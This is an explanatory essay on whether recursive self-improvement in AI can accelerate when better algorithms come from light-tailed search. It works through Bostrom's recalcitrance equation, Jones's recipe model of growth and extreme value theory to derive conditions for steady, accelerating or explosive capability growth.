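# Can recursive self-improvement accelerate if better algorithms are found by light-tailed search?

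## What is being claimed about self-improving AI and the search for better algorithms?

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve AI, and the improved systems then do more of the improving. Modest forms of it already exist. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of this feedback, lists AI systems that have found better optimization methods for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices and helped to write the code of newer systems. Some forecasters expect progress to keep accelerating as AI takes over more of this work, but this is disputed. One reason for doubt is that AI research can be seen as a search, in which researchers try many candidate algorithms and keep the best. If very good algorithms are rare enough, each further gain requires trying many times more candidates than the last, and a much faster searcher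 may only keep progress going at its old pace.

### Good's argument and Bostrom's equation

The idea of an "intelligence explosion" goes back to the statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow.

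The argument implies a sequence of ever better machines, but leaves open how much better each one is and how long it takes to build. If the improvements shrink or take increasingly long, the sequence can continue forever without an explosion. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called the missing quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further a system improves by using its gains to improve itself.

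The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), offered a simple equation for this:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Thorstad (2024) explains in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Bostrom expected optimization power to grow quickly after "crossover", the point at which the system does most of the work of improving itself, and he thought recalcitrance would probably fall. He concluded that going from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, rather than decades.

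Everything depends on how recalcitrance behaves. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, worked through two cases. Let I be the system's intelligence. Suppose that the system contributes optimization power in proportion to its intelligence, aI, while outside researchers contribute a fixed amount b. If recalcitrance is a constant k, then

dI/dt = (aI + b) / k

A smarter system improves faster, and intelligence grows exponentially. Once the outside help is negligible, intelligence doubles at a constant interval of (k/a) × ln 2 units of time.

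Now let recalcitrance rise in line with intelligence, as cI + d:

dI/dt = (aI + b) / (cI + d)

As I becomes large, b and d stop mattering and the rate approaches a/c, so growth becomes linear. The system gets better at improving itself, but further improvement gets harder just as fast. Benthall has the rate approaching a/c from below, which is true only if ad is greater than bc. If ad is less than bc, the rate falls toward a/c from above. Ben Hoffman derives the same result in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, using a version without outside help, and describes it as "no acceleration at all."

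Hoffman also works through a more dramatic case from Bostrom's book. Suppose that a fixed team of researchers doubles a system's capacity at regular intervals. Constant effort is then producing ever larger gains, so recalcitrance must be falling as intelligence rises. If the system itself replaces the team, dI/dt becomes proportional to I², and intelligence reaches infinity at a finite date. In Bostrom's numerical illustration, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and without limit at 18. The assumption of a fixed team is weak. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is the usual example of such growth, but it is not evidence that recalcitrance falls, because the effort behind it grew enormously. Thorstad cites an economic study by Bloom and colleagues that found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell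 eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, which rising investment made up for.

Benthall expects recalcitrance to rise because a system finds the easiest improvements first and then has to search for harder and harder ones. He goes too far in writing that Bostrom does not mention this possibility. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom expected diminishing returns from better diet, from drugs and eventually from computer emulations of human brains. He found recalcitrance hard to judge for AI algorithms, but thought it could be very low if only one insight were missing.

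Benthall argues that prediction, a skill any intelligent system needs, is highly resistant to self-improvement. An AI can't improve the accuracy of a statistical calculation that is already exact, or run it faster than its hardware allows, so further improvement would soon require better hardware and more data. He concludes that worry about an intelligence explosion is misplaced and that attention should go to policy on data and computing hardware instead, though he grants that his case is "not a decisive argument."

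Benthall's argument is far from decisive. Both sides agree that improvement must stop somewhere, but growth could still be very rapid up to a ceiling far above human ability. The speed depends on how steeply recalcitrance rises just above human level, which Benthall does not measure. In his own equation, if recalcitrance is 1,000 + I, it rises by only about 10 percent as intelligence (I) goes from 1 to 100. Growth over that range would be almost exponential, and would become close to linear only much later.

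### Research as a search

To go further, we need an account of how the effort of searching rises, and economics has one. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022), which builds on a 1997 model by Samuel Kortum, treats each new idea as a recipe whose productivity is a random draw from a probability distribution. The economy uses only the best recipe found so far. Most recipes are useless, like chicken ice cream (an example attributed to George Akerlof), but a useless one wastes only the effort of trying it.

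Jones writes about whole economies. When his model is applied to AI, a draw is one candidate algorithm or idea that someone tries and evaluates. Cumulative search, K, is the total number of draws so far. Capability, Z, is the quality of the best algorithm found, on some stated scale. The tail probability, which Jones writes as F̄(z), is the chance that a single draw is better than level z, so it takes 1/F̄(z) draws on average to beat that level.

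The number of draws needed to beat a given level depends heavily on how quickly the tail probability falls. In a light tail, such as that of the exponential or normal distribution, it falls at least exponentially as the level rises. In a heavy tail it falls more slowly than any exponential. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, which economists often use for incomes and city sizes. The table gives the average number of draws needed to beat each level under one distribution of each kind.

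| Level to beat | Exponential, F̄ = 10^(−z) | Normal, level in standard deviations above the mean | Pareto, F̄ = z^(−2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 100 | 44 | 4 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 741 | 9 |
| 4 | 10,000 | about 31,600 | 16 |

In the exponential column, each step multiplies the amount of search by ten. In the normal column, the multiplier grows from about 7 to 17 to 43, and in the Pareto column it shrinks towards one.

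The hazard rate, h, puts this in a single number. It is the proportional rate at which the tail probability falls as the level rises:

h(z) = −F̄′(z) / F̄(z)

A hazard rate of 0.02 means that raising the bar by one unit makes success on the next draw about 2 percent less likely. The hazard rate is constant for the exponential distribution, rises for the normal and falls for the Pareto. When the hazard rate is a constant h, each further unit of capability multiplies the search needed by the same factor, e^h, which is stable recalcitrance. In the table's exponential column, that factor is ten, so h is ln 10, or about 2.3.

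The search model differs from the more familiar picture of ideas running out. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish go first, and those left are deeper and shrewder. In the search model, every draw comes from the same distribution, and progress gets harder only because the algorithm to beat keeps getting better.

Stable recalcitrance is also easy to confuse with the constant recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation, but the two have nearly opposite consequences. Under constant recalcitrance, every unit of capability takes the same number of draws, say 9,000. Under stable recalcitrance, every unit multiplies the cumulative number of draws by the same factor. If that factor is ten, going from level 3 to level 4 raises the total from 1,000 draws to 10,000, which takes 9,000 new ones. The next unit takes 90,000 and the one after it 900,000. In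 Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance is then rising tenfold with every unit, far more steeply than in Benthall's equation.

Suppose each unit of capability takes ten times as much cumulative search as the last. A laboratory that makes 9,000 draws every year gets from level 3 to level 4 in one year. At the same rate, the next unit takes ten years and the one after that takes a hundred. But if the laboratory increases its draws tenfold each year, from 9,000 to 90,000 to 900,000, then, luck aside, it gains one unit a year. Jones credits Kortum with the general point that exponentially growing search, applied to an exponential tail, gives only linear growth.

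In 2013, Yudkowsky described an early form of this worry as one of several positions in the debate, without endorsing it. In what he called the "intelligence fizzle," search spaces are so vast that w units of cognitive work return only log(w), and reinvesting the return hardly helps. With base-ten logarithms, a million units of work return 6, and adding that 6 to the million raises the return to 6.000003. This calculation assumes that the gain adds to the work available. If each unit of capability instead multiplied the speed of the work, reinvestment could matter a great deal.

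Yudkowsky offered the evolution of the human brain as evidence on the other side. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which is hard to reconcile with exponentially rising difficulty. However, elapsed time is only a rough measure of how many variants evolution tried, and Yudkowsky calls the comparison heavily oversimplified.

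### Three meanings of acceleration

People who disagree about whether AI progress will accelerate often mean different things by "accelerate". In the weakest sense, progress accelerates if capability rises by more each year than the year before. If capability in successive years is 1, 4, 9 and 16, progress accelerates in this sense because the yearly gains are 3, 5 and 7, even though the growth rate falls from 300% to 125% to 78%.

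A stronger claim is that growth is super-exponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate itself rises. In exponential growth, the percentage rate is constant and can be low. One example, from a post on the blog of CITP, a research center at Princeton, is a savings account at 1 percent interest, which grows exponentially without making anyone suddenly rich. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold.

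The most extreme claim is infinite growth in finite time, as in Bostrom's 18-month example. The claim is that such a curve fits well until some limit intervenes, not that a real quantity will become infinite. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) uses "explosion" in this sense and models AI research as a stream of randomly arriving ideas. It finds that randomness doesn't change the condition for an explosion but gives it a range of possible dates. A rising percentage growth rate is not enough to produce infinite growth in finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. If the pattern continues, growth is super-exponential, but the measure is still finite at every future date.

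The laboratory whose search grows tenfold a year does not accelerate even in the weakest sense. It gains one unit every year, so its percentage growth falls, from 33 percent between levels 3 and 4 to 25 percent between levels 4 and 5. The weakest sense is the natural one to test because a process that fails it cannot sustain either of the others.

Steady progress can still be very fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that if self-improvement only ran the existing trend at ten times its speed, society would face a decade of progress every year, with many of the same dangers as accelerating progress, even though the curve would keep its shape. In the search example, a laboratory whose search began to grow a hundredfold a year instead of tenfold would gain two units a year instead of one, and would stay at that pace unless something else changed.

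If very good algorithms are exponentially rare, and stay just as rare as AI improves, can AI systems speed up their own search enough for capability to rise by more each year? Does the evidence on algorithmic progress and on how today's AI affects research suggest that these assumptions hold and that search is growing fast enough?

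## How fast must search grow for capability to accelerate?

The laboratory that gained one unit of capability a year had to increase its draws tenfold every year. Calculating how fast draws must grow for each year's gain to exceed the last requires a formula for how capability rises with search. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, has several, and Jones gave an unusually simple one in the 2023 *Journal of Political Economy* version of *Recipes and Economic Growth*.

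### The best of many draws

Suppose that someone makes K independent draws from one unchanging, continuous distribution and keeps the best, Z. The chance that the next draw will beat it, F̄(Z), shrinks as K grows. Jones's theorem is that K × F̄(Z) nevertheless settles into a stable distribution. For any m of zero or more,

Pr[K × F̄(Z) ≥ m] → e^(−m) as K → ∞

So when K is large, F̄(Z) is roughly ε/K, where ε is an exponentially distributed random number with mean 1. This is true for light tails, heavy tails and distributions with a maximum.

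The best of K draws, Z, lies at or below a level x exactly when every draw does, which has probability (1 − F̄(x))^K. Since the tail probability falls as the level rises, K × F̄(Z) is at least m exactly when Z lies at or below the level whose tail probability is m/K. The probability of this is (1 − m/K)^K, which tends to e^(−m) as K grows.

Sabhapandit (2019), in *Extremes and Records*, points out that the last of n independent draws is as likely as any other to be the best, so its chance of setting a record is 1/n. After 1,000 draws, the next one has a 1 in 1,001 chance of being a record, whatever the shape of the distribution. Jones's theorem extends this to a searcher who already has a particular best draw, with ε measuring how lucky that draw was. After 1,000 draws, one searcher in ten has at most about a 1 in 9,500 chance of beating their best draw with the next one, while another one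 in ten has at least about a 1 in 430 chance.

By the same symmetry, the best of 2K draws is equally likely to be in the first half or the second, so doubling the number of draws gives only an even chance of any improvement. Sabhapandit adds up each draw's chance of setting a record, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, and finds that K draws produce about ln K + 0.58 records on average, counting the first draw. A thousand draws yield about 7.5 records and a million yield about 14.4. The tail affects how large the improvements are, but not how many there are.

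### From draws to capability

Setting ε to its average of 1 removes the luck and leaves F̄(Z) = 1/K, which we can solve for Z. With an exponential tail, F̄(z) = e^(−hz), the answer is

Z = ln K / h

Including luck adds a random term, −(ln ε)/h, which doesn't grow with K. Measured in units of progress that each take ten times as much search, its standard deviation is about 0.56. That is negligible over twenty units, but over two or three it could easily hide or mimic acceleration. Jones averages out the luck across many sectors of the economy, each with its own best recipe, but a field that depends on a single best algorithm can't do this.

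The Weibull distribution, with F̄(z) = e^(−z^b), takes one more step. If z has this distribution, z^b has an exponential one with a hazard rate of 1, so the best value of z^b is about ln K and

Z = (ln K)^(1/b)

When b is 1, the tail is exponential, as before. When b is 2, the tail is much like a normal distribution's. When b is 1/2, the tail is heavy and capability rises with the square of ln K.

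For the normal distribution, Sabhapandit derives √(2 ln K) as the leading term for the largest of K draws, measured in standard deviations above the mean. This formula gives slightly high values. For a billion draws it gives 6.4, while the true figure is about 6.

A Pareto tail, F̄(z) = z^(−a), gives Z = K^(1/a), a power of the number of draws instead of a power of its logarithm. If a is 2, a hundred times as many draws make the best one ten times as good. Distributions with a maximum are at the other extreme. For draws spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best can never exceed 1 and is about 1 − 1/K, so ten times as many draws close nine-tenths of the remaining gap.

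The table adds two more cases that Jones works out. The Gompertz distribution, which demographers use to model length of life, has a much thinner tail than the normal. The lognormal describes quantities whose logarithm is normal. Jones discusses it among the thin-tailed distributions, but it counts as heavy-tailed here because its tail falls more slowly than any exponential.

| Distribution | Best of K draws, approximately | Hazard rate | Capability if K grows exponentially over time |
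|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 1 − 1/K | Rises | Levels off at 1 |
| Gompertz | ln(ln K) / b | Rises | Logarithm of time |
| Normal | √(2 ln K) | Rises | Square root of time |
| Exponential | ln K / h | Constant | Straight line |
| Weibull with b = 1/2 | (ln K)² | Falls | Square of time |
| Lognormal | e^√(2 ln K) | Falls eventually | Accelerates eventually, at a falling percentage rate |
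| Pareto | K^(1/a) | Falls | Exponential growth |

If search grows exponentially, capability growth slows when the tail is thinner than exponential and eventually speeds up when it is heavier.

### The condition for acceleration

The pattern in the table follows from a general condition, which takes a little calculus. Define the cumulative hazard as H(z) = −ln F̄(z). Its slope at any level is the hazard rate, h(z). Leaving out the luck, F̄(Z) = 1/K becomes

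ln K = H(Z)

Let g be the proportional growth rate of cumulative search, (dK/dt)/K. Differentiating both sides with respect to time gives

g = h(Z) × dZ/dt, or dZ/dt = g / h(Z)

This resembles Bostrom's equation, with the hazard rate in place of recalcitrance and, in the numerator, the percentage growth of search in place of the amount of effort. A large research effort that has stopped growing therefore produces results more and more slowly.

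New draws arrive at the rate dK/dt, and each has about a 1/K chance of being an improvement, so g is the average number of improvements a year. When the tail is exponential, each improvement beats the old best by 1/h on average, however good the old best was. A laboratory whose cumulative search grows tenfold a year makes about 2.3 improvements a year, each worth about 0.43 units, for a total of about one unit a year. Since the average improvement doesn't get bigger, capability can accelerate only if improvements come more often.

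Differentiating once more gives the condition for any tail with a smooth hazard rate:

d²Z/dt² = [dg/dt − h′(Z) × (dZ/dt)²] / h(Z)

Capability accelerates when the expression in square brackets is positive. If recalcitrance is stable, the hazard rate is constant and h′ is zero, so capability accelerates if and only if g is rising, meaning that cumulative search grows super-exponentially. If the hazard rate is rising, super-exponential search is still necessary but may not be enough, because g has to rise fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty. If the hazard rate is falling, the second term favors acceleration, so exponential search is sufficient, and even search whose growth rate is falling slightly may be enough.

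Suppose each unit of capability takes ten times as much search as the last, and the yearly multiplier on cumulative search doubles every year, from 10 to 20 to 40 to 80. The yearly gains are then 1, 1.3, 1.6 and 1.9 units. This is acceleration only in the weak sense that each year's gain is larger than the last. By the tenth year, the gain is 3.7 units, but cumulative search has grown by a factor of about 3.5 × 10^23. Capability growth also isn't super-exponential, because if the laboratory began at level 3, its percentage growth would fall from 33 percent in the first year to 28 percent in the fourth.

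If recalcitrance is stable, capability can grow exponentially only if ln K does, and the same is true of super-exponential growth. Some forecasters mean super-exponential growth when they discuss acceleration. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines self-sustaining acceleration as the percentage growth rate of algorithmic efficiency rising as efficiency rises, with outside inputs held fixed.

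### Search speed and cumulative search

The condition concerns cumulative search, K, but a laboratory controls its search speed, s, the number of draws it makes each year. Since g = s/K, g rises only while s is growing by a larger percentage than K. If s is constant, K grows in proportion to time, and capability rises only with the logarithm of time.

A one-time increase in the growth rate of search speed can therefore produce temporary acceleration. For example, a laboratory might make 1,000 draws a year for ten years and reach level 4, gaining 0.05 units in the last year. It then increases its draws tenfold every year. Over the next four years it makes 10,000, 100,000, a million and ten million draws, and gains 0.30, 0.78, 0.97 and 0.997 units. The gains are approaching the limit of one unit a year set by tenfold growth and will never exceed it, although the first two years look like the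 start of a takeoff. To keep accelerating, the laboratory would have to keep raising the multiplier above ten.

Catching up can take much longer when search grows more slowly. If the same laboratory's search speed starts to double every year instead of growing tenfold, it makes 2,000 draws in the eleventh year, 4,000 in the twelfth and 8,000 in the thirteenth. Its gains in those years are 0.08, 0.12 and 0.18 units, and later gains approach a limit of 0.30. A few years of rising gains after a burst of investment are therefore weak evidence that capability will keep accelerating.

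### The normal distribution gets harder and harder

The claim that each unit of capability multiplies the search by the same factor is much stronger than the claim that very good algorithms are exponentially rare. The normal distribution, for example, has a light tail, but the factor rises from 43 between levels 3 and 4 to about 290 between levels 5 and 6.

| Level, in standard deviations above the mean | Average draws needed to beat it | Multiple of the previous level | Hazard rate |
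|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | – | 1.5 |
| 2 | 44 | 7 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 741 | 17 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 31,600 | 43 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 3.5 million | 110 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 1 billion | 290 | 6.2 |

Each multiplier is roughly two and a half times the one before. The ratio approaches e (about 2.7) far out in the tail, because the hazard rate there rises by almost exactly one per standard deviation.

*When Should a Principal Delegate to an Agent in Selection Processes?* (2025) proves that the normal hazard rate never falls. The tail probability at a positive level x is the area under the bell curve beyond x. Multiplying the curve's height at each point u in that tail by u/x can only increase the area, because u is at least x, and the enlarged area equals the curve's height at x divided by x. The hazard rate h(x) is the curve's height at x divided by the tail probability, so it is at least x. Its slope is h(x) × (h(x)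 − x), which therefore can't be negative.

With this tail, a laboratory that multiplies its cumulative search K by ten every year makes smaller capability gains each year. Starting at 3 standard deviations, with 741 draws, it gains about 0.64 standard deviations in the first year, then 0.56, 0.50 and 0.45. To gain one standard deviation every year, it would have to multiply K by 43, then 110, then 290. Even super-exponential search can be too slow. If ln K grows like t^1.5, the growth rate of search keeps rising, but capability grows like t^0.75 and keeps slowing. Capability accelerates only if ln K grows faster than t².

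Many familiar distributions have hazard rates that never fall. *Multivariate Log-Concave Distributions as a Nearly Parametric Model* (2009) proves this for every one-dimensional log-concave distribution, meaning one whose log density never curves upward. *Inference and Modeling with Log-concave Distributions* (2010) lists the normal and logistic distributions as log-concave, along with the gamma and Weibull when their shape parameters are at least 1. For all of these, capability can't accelerate unless the growth rate of search is rising.

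### A limit for every light tail

Some distributions have a falling hazard rate but a tail that still falls at least exponentially. Suppose 999 in 1,000 candidate algorithms are ordinary, with F̄(z) = 10^(−z), and the remaining one is promising, with F̄(z) = 10^(−z/2). Below about level 6, most successes are ordinary algorithms, and each further unit of capability takes about ten times as much search as the last. Well above level 6, nearly all successes are promising algorithms, and each unit takes only about 3.2 times as much search as the last. A laboratory whose search grows tenfold a year would gain about one unit a year at first and almost two later, so its capability would accelerate even though the growth rate of its search stayed the same.

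Whether such a case counts as light-tailed depends on the definition. *Testing Tail Weight of a Distribution Via Hazard Rate* (2020) calls a distribution light-tailed if its hazard rate never falls and heavy-tailed if it falls, which would make this mixture heavy-tailed. *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011) uses a broader definition, calling a distribution light-tailed if the average of e^(λX) is finite for some positive λ, where X is the value of a draw. The mixture is light-tailed under that definition.

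The broader definition is enough to put a limit on acceleration. Call the average C. Every draw above level z contributes at least e^(λz) to it, so F̄(z) × e^(λz) can't exceed C, and F̄(z) is at most C × e^(−λz). Combining this with F̄(Z) = 1/K gives

ln K ≥ λZ − ln C

In the long run, ln K has to grow at least in proportion to capability. If search grows exponentially at rate g, capability must stay below a straight line with a slope of g/λ. Yearly gains can rise for a while, as they do in the mixture, or keep rising towards a limit, but their long-run average can't exceed g/λ. For yearly gains to rise without limit, search has to grow faster than exponentially over time, whatever the shape of the light tail.

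If the tail is light, the bound rules out endless acceleration from exponential search, but it doesn't determine how long a temporary acceleration might last. In the example, the change could just as easily have come at level 60 as at level 6. A forecaster who knows only that the tail is light therefore can't rule out acceleration that lasts throughout the period being forecast.

### Combining ideas

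Jones studied light tails for a different reason, which was to find out whether growth could be exponential without assuming that ideas have a Pareto tail. Economies have grown roughly exponentially for a long time, and Kortum's model could explain this with exponentially growing search only by making that strong assumption. Jones shows that growth can also be exponential with light tails if the number of draws grows fast enough, and argues that combining ideas makes this possible.

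Think of each idea as a recipe that includes or leaves out each of N ingredients. There are 2^N possible recipes. If N itself grows exponentially, K grows as an exponential of an exponential, which Jones calls combinatorial growth. With an exponential tail,

Z = ln(2^N) / h = N × (ln 2) / h

and capability simply grows in proportion to the number of ingredients. On the tenfold scale, 10 ingredients make about a thousand recipes and reach level 3. Twenty make about a million and reach level 6, while 40 make about a trillion and reach level 12. This satisfies the condition for acceleration with room to spare, because the growth rate of K is proportional to the number of new ingredients a year, and that number is growing exponentially.

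If N grows at rate n, capability grows at rate n/2 with a normal tail and n/b with a Weibull tail. Jones proves that, for a smooth distribution without a maximum, capability growth settles at n/α exactly when z × h(z) becomes proportional to z^α far out in the tail, for some positive α. The Gompertz tail is too thin to meet this condition, so even combinatorial growth in K gives only steady gains. With a lognormal tail, combinatorial growth in K makes capability grow super-exponentially, and capability would grow exponentially if log K rose only with the square of time.

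Nobody can try all of the roughly trillion recipes that 40 ingredients allow, and a 41st ingredient would add another trillion. Jones suggests that only the good recipes may take time to evaluate, just as chess grandmasters often find the best move among a rapidly growing number of possible lines. Doubling the number of recipes also produces only about 0.7 new records on average, so a researcher who adds a fixed number of ingredients each year has, on average, a fixed number of real improvements to handle each year.

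That shows the good recipes would be few, but not how a researcher could find them without trying the rest too. When the only way to judge an algorithm is to train a model with it, every draw uses computing power, so combinatorial growth in draws would need combinatorial growth in computing power. Jones's mechanism can work for AI only if good judgment, or tests that use little computing power, can rule out almost all combinations in advance.

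Recipes that share most of their ingredients are also likely to be similar in quality, but the theorem assumes independent draws. Jones leaves this problem to later work but notes that it may not matter much if the similarity fades quickly, because each block of similar draws then behaves like a single draw. Suppose every 1,000 candidates amount to one independent draw, and the tail is exponential, with each tenfold increase in draws adding one unit of capability. Capability is then three units lower at every date, with the same yearly gains.

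Stronger dependence between draws changes the answer. Sabhapandit also considers a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step up or down. The highest point it reaches grows with the square root of the number of steps, even if the steps are light-tailed. After a million steps, it is on average about 800 times the standard deviation of one step, while the best of a million independent normal draws is less than 5 standard deviations above the mean. A search that modifies its last algorithm at random is closer to the random walk, where exponentially growing search would give exponentially growing capability. The condition for acceleration derived above applies to searches that start afresh with each draw.

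In Jones's model, combining ingredients is not enough to make capability accelerate. If a fixed number of researchers each add a fixed number of ingredients a year, N grows linearly, K grows exponentially and, with an exponential tail, capability gains the same amount every year. Jones gets exponential growth from an increasing number of researchers. The model also allows ingredients to become easier to evaluate as they accumulate. If a fixed team's yearly output of new ingredients rises with the square root of N, then N grows with the square of time and capability accelerates.

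## Can a self-improving system make its own search grow fast enough?

In the examples so far, the laboratory chose how fast to search. In recursive self-improvement, the algorithms it has already found help to set the pace. A better algorithm might design experiments faster or need less computing power for each one, so search speed becomes a function of capability, s(Z), and

dK/dt = s(Z)

The rest of the search model stays the same.

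### The condition with feedback

Capability rises at the rate g/h(Z), where g is s/K. Since 1/K is roughly the tail probability at the current level, this becomes

dZ/dt = s(Z) × F̄(Z) × 1/h(Z)

Progress per year is the number of draws, times the chance that each one beats the record, times roughly the average gain when one does. As capability rises, search speed rises at the proportional rate s′/s per unit. Meanwhile the chance of success falls at the rate h, and the average gain falls at the rate h′/h. Capability accelerates if the rise outweighs both falls:

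s′(Z)/s(Z) > h(Z) + h′(Z)/h(Z)

For an exponential tail, h′ is zero, so the condition becomes s′/s > h. Each unit of capability has to multiply search speed by a larger factor than it multiplies the amount of search needed for the next unit.

Suppose again that each unit of capability takes ten times as much search as the last, and that the first takes 12 months. The table shows what happens if each unit also multiplies search speed by two, ten or twenty.

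| Search speed multiplied by | First three units take (months) | Time for five units |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 60, 300 | 781 years |
| 10 | 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
| 20 | 12, 6, 3 | 23 months |

A system that doubles its search speed with each unit of capability is improving itself substantially, but each unit still takes five times as long as the one before. If its search speed instead grows twentyfold with each unit, each unit takes half as long as the one before, and the total time stays under 24 months no matter how many units the system gains.

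Giving the laboratory twice as much computing power from the start would halve all the times in the table. The doubling system would then take 6, 30 and 150 months, so it would still slow down by the same factor.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a similar test for recursive self-improvement. A system shows "recursive gain" if it helps to produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a greater one with the same resources. Under stable recalcitrance, a successor always needs more draws for its next unit of improvement than its producer did. The system can therefore pass the test only if work is measured in time or computing power and the successor uses enough less per draw to make up for the larger number.

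### Two meanings of super-exponential search

With an exponential tail, cumulative search must grow super-exponentially over time for progress to accelerate, but each improvement doesn't have to help the search more than the last one did. In the twentyfold system, every unit of capability multiplies search speed by the same factor, so search speed is only exponential in capability. Cumulative search still grows super-exponentially over time, increasing tenfold in 12 months, then tenfold in 6 and tenfold in 3, because the units of capability arrive faster and faster.

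So search speed only needs to grow exponentially with capability, with a larger exponent than the tail's. This condition is much less exotic than "super-exponential search" suggests, but whether real systems meet it is an empirical question.

A normal tail requires search speed to grow faster. Its hazard rate h has slope h × (h − Z), so the right-hand side of the condition becomes 2h − Z, which keeps rising. Search speed must be growing about 35-fold per unit of capability at 3 standard deviations above the mean, and about 550-fold at 6. It must therefore grow super-exponentially with capability as well as over time.

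With a normal tail, no fixed multiplier keeps progress accelerating for long. If a system starts at 3 standard deviations, multiplies its search speed by 20 with each standard deviation it gains, and takes 12 months for the first step, the next step takes 67 months and the one after that takes 82 years. With a multiplier of 1,000, the steps after the first take 1.3, 0.4 and 0.3 months, which would look like an explosion. But the following ones take 0.6, 3.4 and 51 months, because the difficulty is by then growing more than 1,000-fold with each step.

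### How much does capability speed up search?

The computer scientist Aaron Roth described an early toy model of this feedback. Research, R, accumulates at a rate equal to the system's intelligence, I, which is itself a function of R. If I equals R, intelligence grows exponentially. If I is the square root of R, it grows linearly. If I is R^(2/3), yearly gains rise, but intelligence grows only with the square of time. If I is the logarithm of R, intelligence is still below 17 after a million time steps, and reaching 30 takes about 370 billion.

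Roth concluded that an exponential explosion requires research without any diminishing returns, which he thought unlikely. The model shows how much depends on the way difficulty grows, but it also makes the strong assumption that research speed equals intelligence, I. Its logarithmic case is the search model with an exponential tail, a hazard rate of 1, and search speed equal to Z. Going from level 10 to level 11 then makes search 10 percent faster, but the next level takes 2.7 times as much search. If research speed were e^I instead of I, intelligence would rise steadily, and if it were e^(2I), intelligence would become infinite in finite time. Logarithmic returns to research alone therefore don't rule out an explosion.

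The CITP blog post uses the same equation as Roth's logarithmic case but treats R itself as intelligence. Intelligence then grows like t log t, slightly faster than a straight line, while Roth's measure barely grows.

*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) gives a reason to expect computer speed to rise exponentially with knowledge. One discovery might be an algorithm that halves the computation needed for a result, another a processor design that gets twice the computation from the same number of gates, and a third a way to fit twice as many gates into the same space. If these discoveries are independent, their gains multiply, so the three together make the computer eight times as fast. Moravec thought this assumption "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete and searching through a growing stock of knowledge takes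 more computation.

Even if every discovery doubles the speed of research, discoveries will come more and more slowly if each one takes ten times as much search as the last. The argument supports the claim that search speed grows exponentially with capability, but it doesn't establish whether the exponent is larger than the tail's, which determines how fast the required search grows.

Some self-improving searches are far more efficient than blind trial and error. Wang (2018), in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, defined one mathematically and simulated a restricted version. The time needed to find the best program grew only with the logarithm of the number of possible programs. With an exponential tail, however, even this search would produce steady progress rather than accelerating progress. The best of N programs has a quality of about ln N / h,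 so if the time needed also rises with ln N, quality rises linearly with time.

### Why the simple model has no mild acceleration

Let c be the proportional rise in search speed per unit of capability, s′/s, and suppose it is constant, so that each unit multiplies search speed by e^c. Let Z₀ be the starting level and v the starting rate of progress. With an exponential tail,

dZ/dt = v × e^((c − h)(Z − Z₀))

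If c equals h, progress stays at v and capability rises in a straight line. Otherwise the solution is

Z = Z₀ − ln(1 − (c − h)vt) / (c − h)

When c is less than h, the expression inside the logarithm grows with time, and capability rises logarithmically. When c is greater than h, that expression shrinks and reaches zero at time 1/((c − h)v), when capability becomes infinite.

There is no intermediate case between steady progress and infinite growth in finite time. If c is even slightly above h, each unit takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before, so infinitely many units take a finite total time. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* describes a forecast with the same structure, in which AI software first doubles in quality in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes about 0.76 times as long as the one before. The infinitely many doublings take 19 months in total.

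The date of infinite growth can be far away, however. If the multiplier in the tenfold example were eleven instead of twenty, the first steps would take 12, 10.9 and 9.9 months. The system would gain about 6.4 units in the first five years, compared with 5 at a steady pace, and about 25 in the first ten. Growth would become infinite after eleven years. An observer would call the acceleration mild for much of that time, even though the equation has no long-run outcome in which it stays mild.

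Moravec's model has the same form above the threshold, and he added human researchers to it. Humans contribute one unit of knowledge per unit of time, and computers contribute in proportion to their speed, which is e^W when knowledge is W:

dW/dt = 1 + e^W

Solving this shows that the computers' share of progress doubles with each doubling time of the old, human-driven Moore's law. If that doubling time is two years, computers contribute an eighth of progress six years before the singularity, a quarter four years before and half two years before. When they contribute an eighth, progress is only 14 percent faster than with humans alone. In the search model, though, humans could make this steady contribution only if their own search grew in proportion to K.

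For acceleration to stay mild, the factor by which search speed outgrows the rarity of better algorithms has to shrink as capability rises. Suppose search speed multiplies by 13.3 between levels 3 and 4, then by 12.5, then by 12, with the multiplier continuing to fall toward 10 in the same pattern. Progress is then proportional to capability, so capability grows exponentially without becoming infinite. If the multiplier falls toward 10 more slowly, capability can become infinite.

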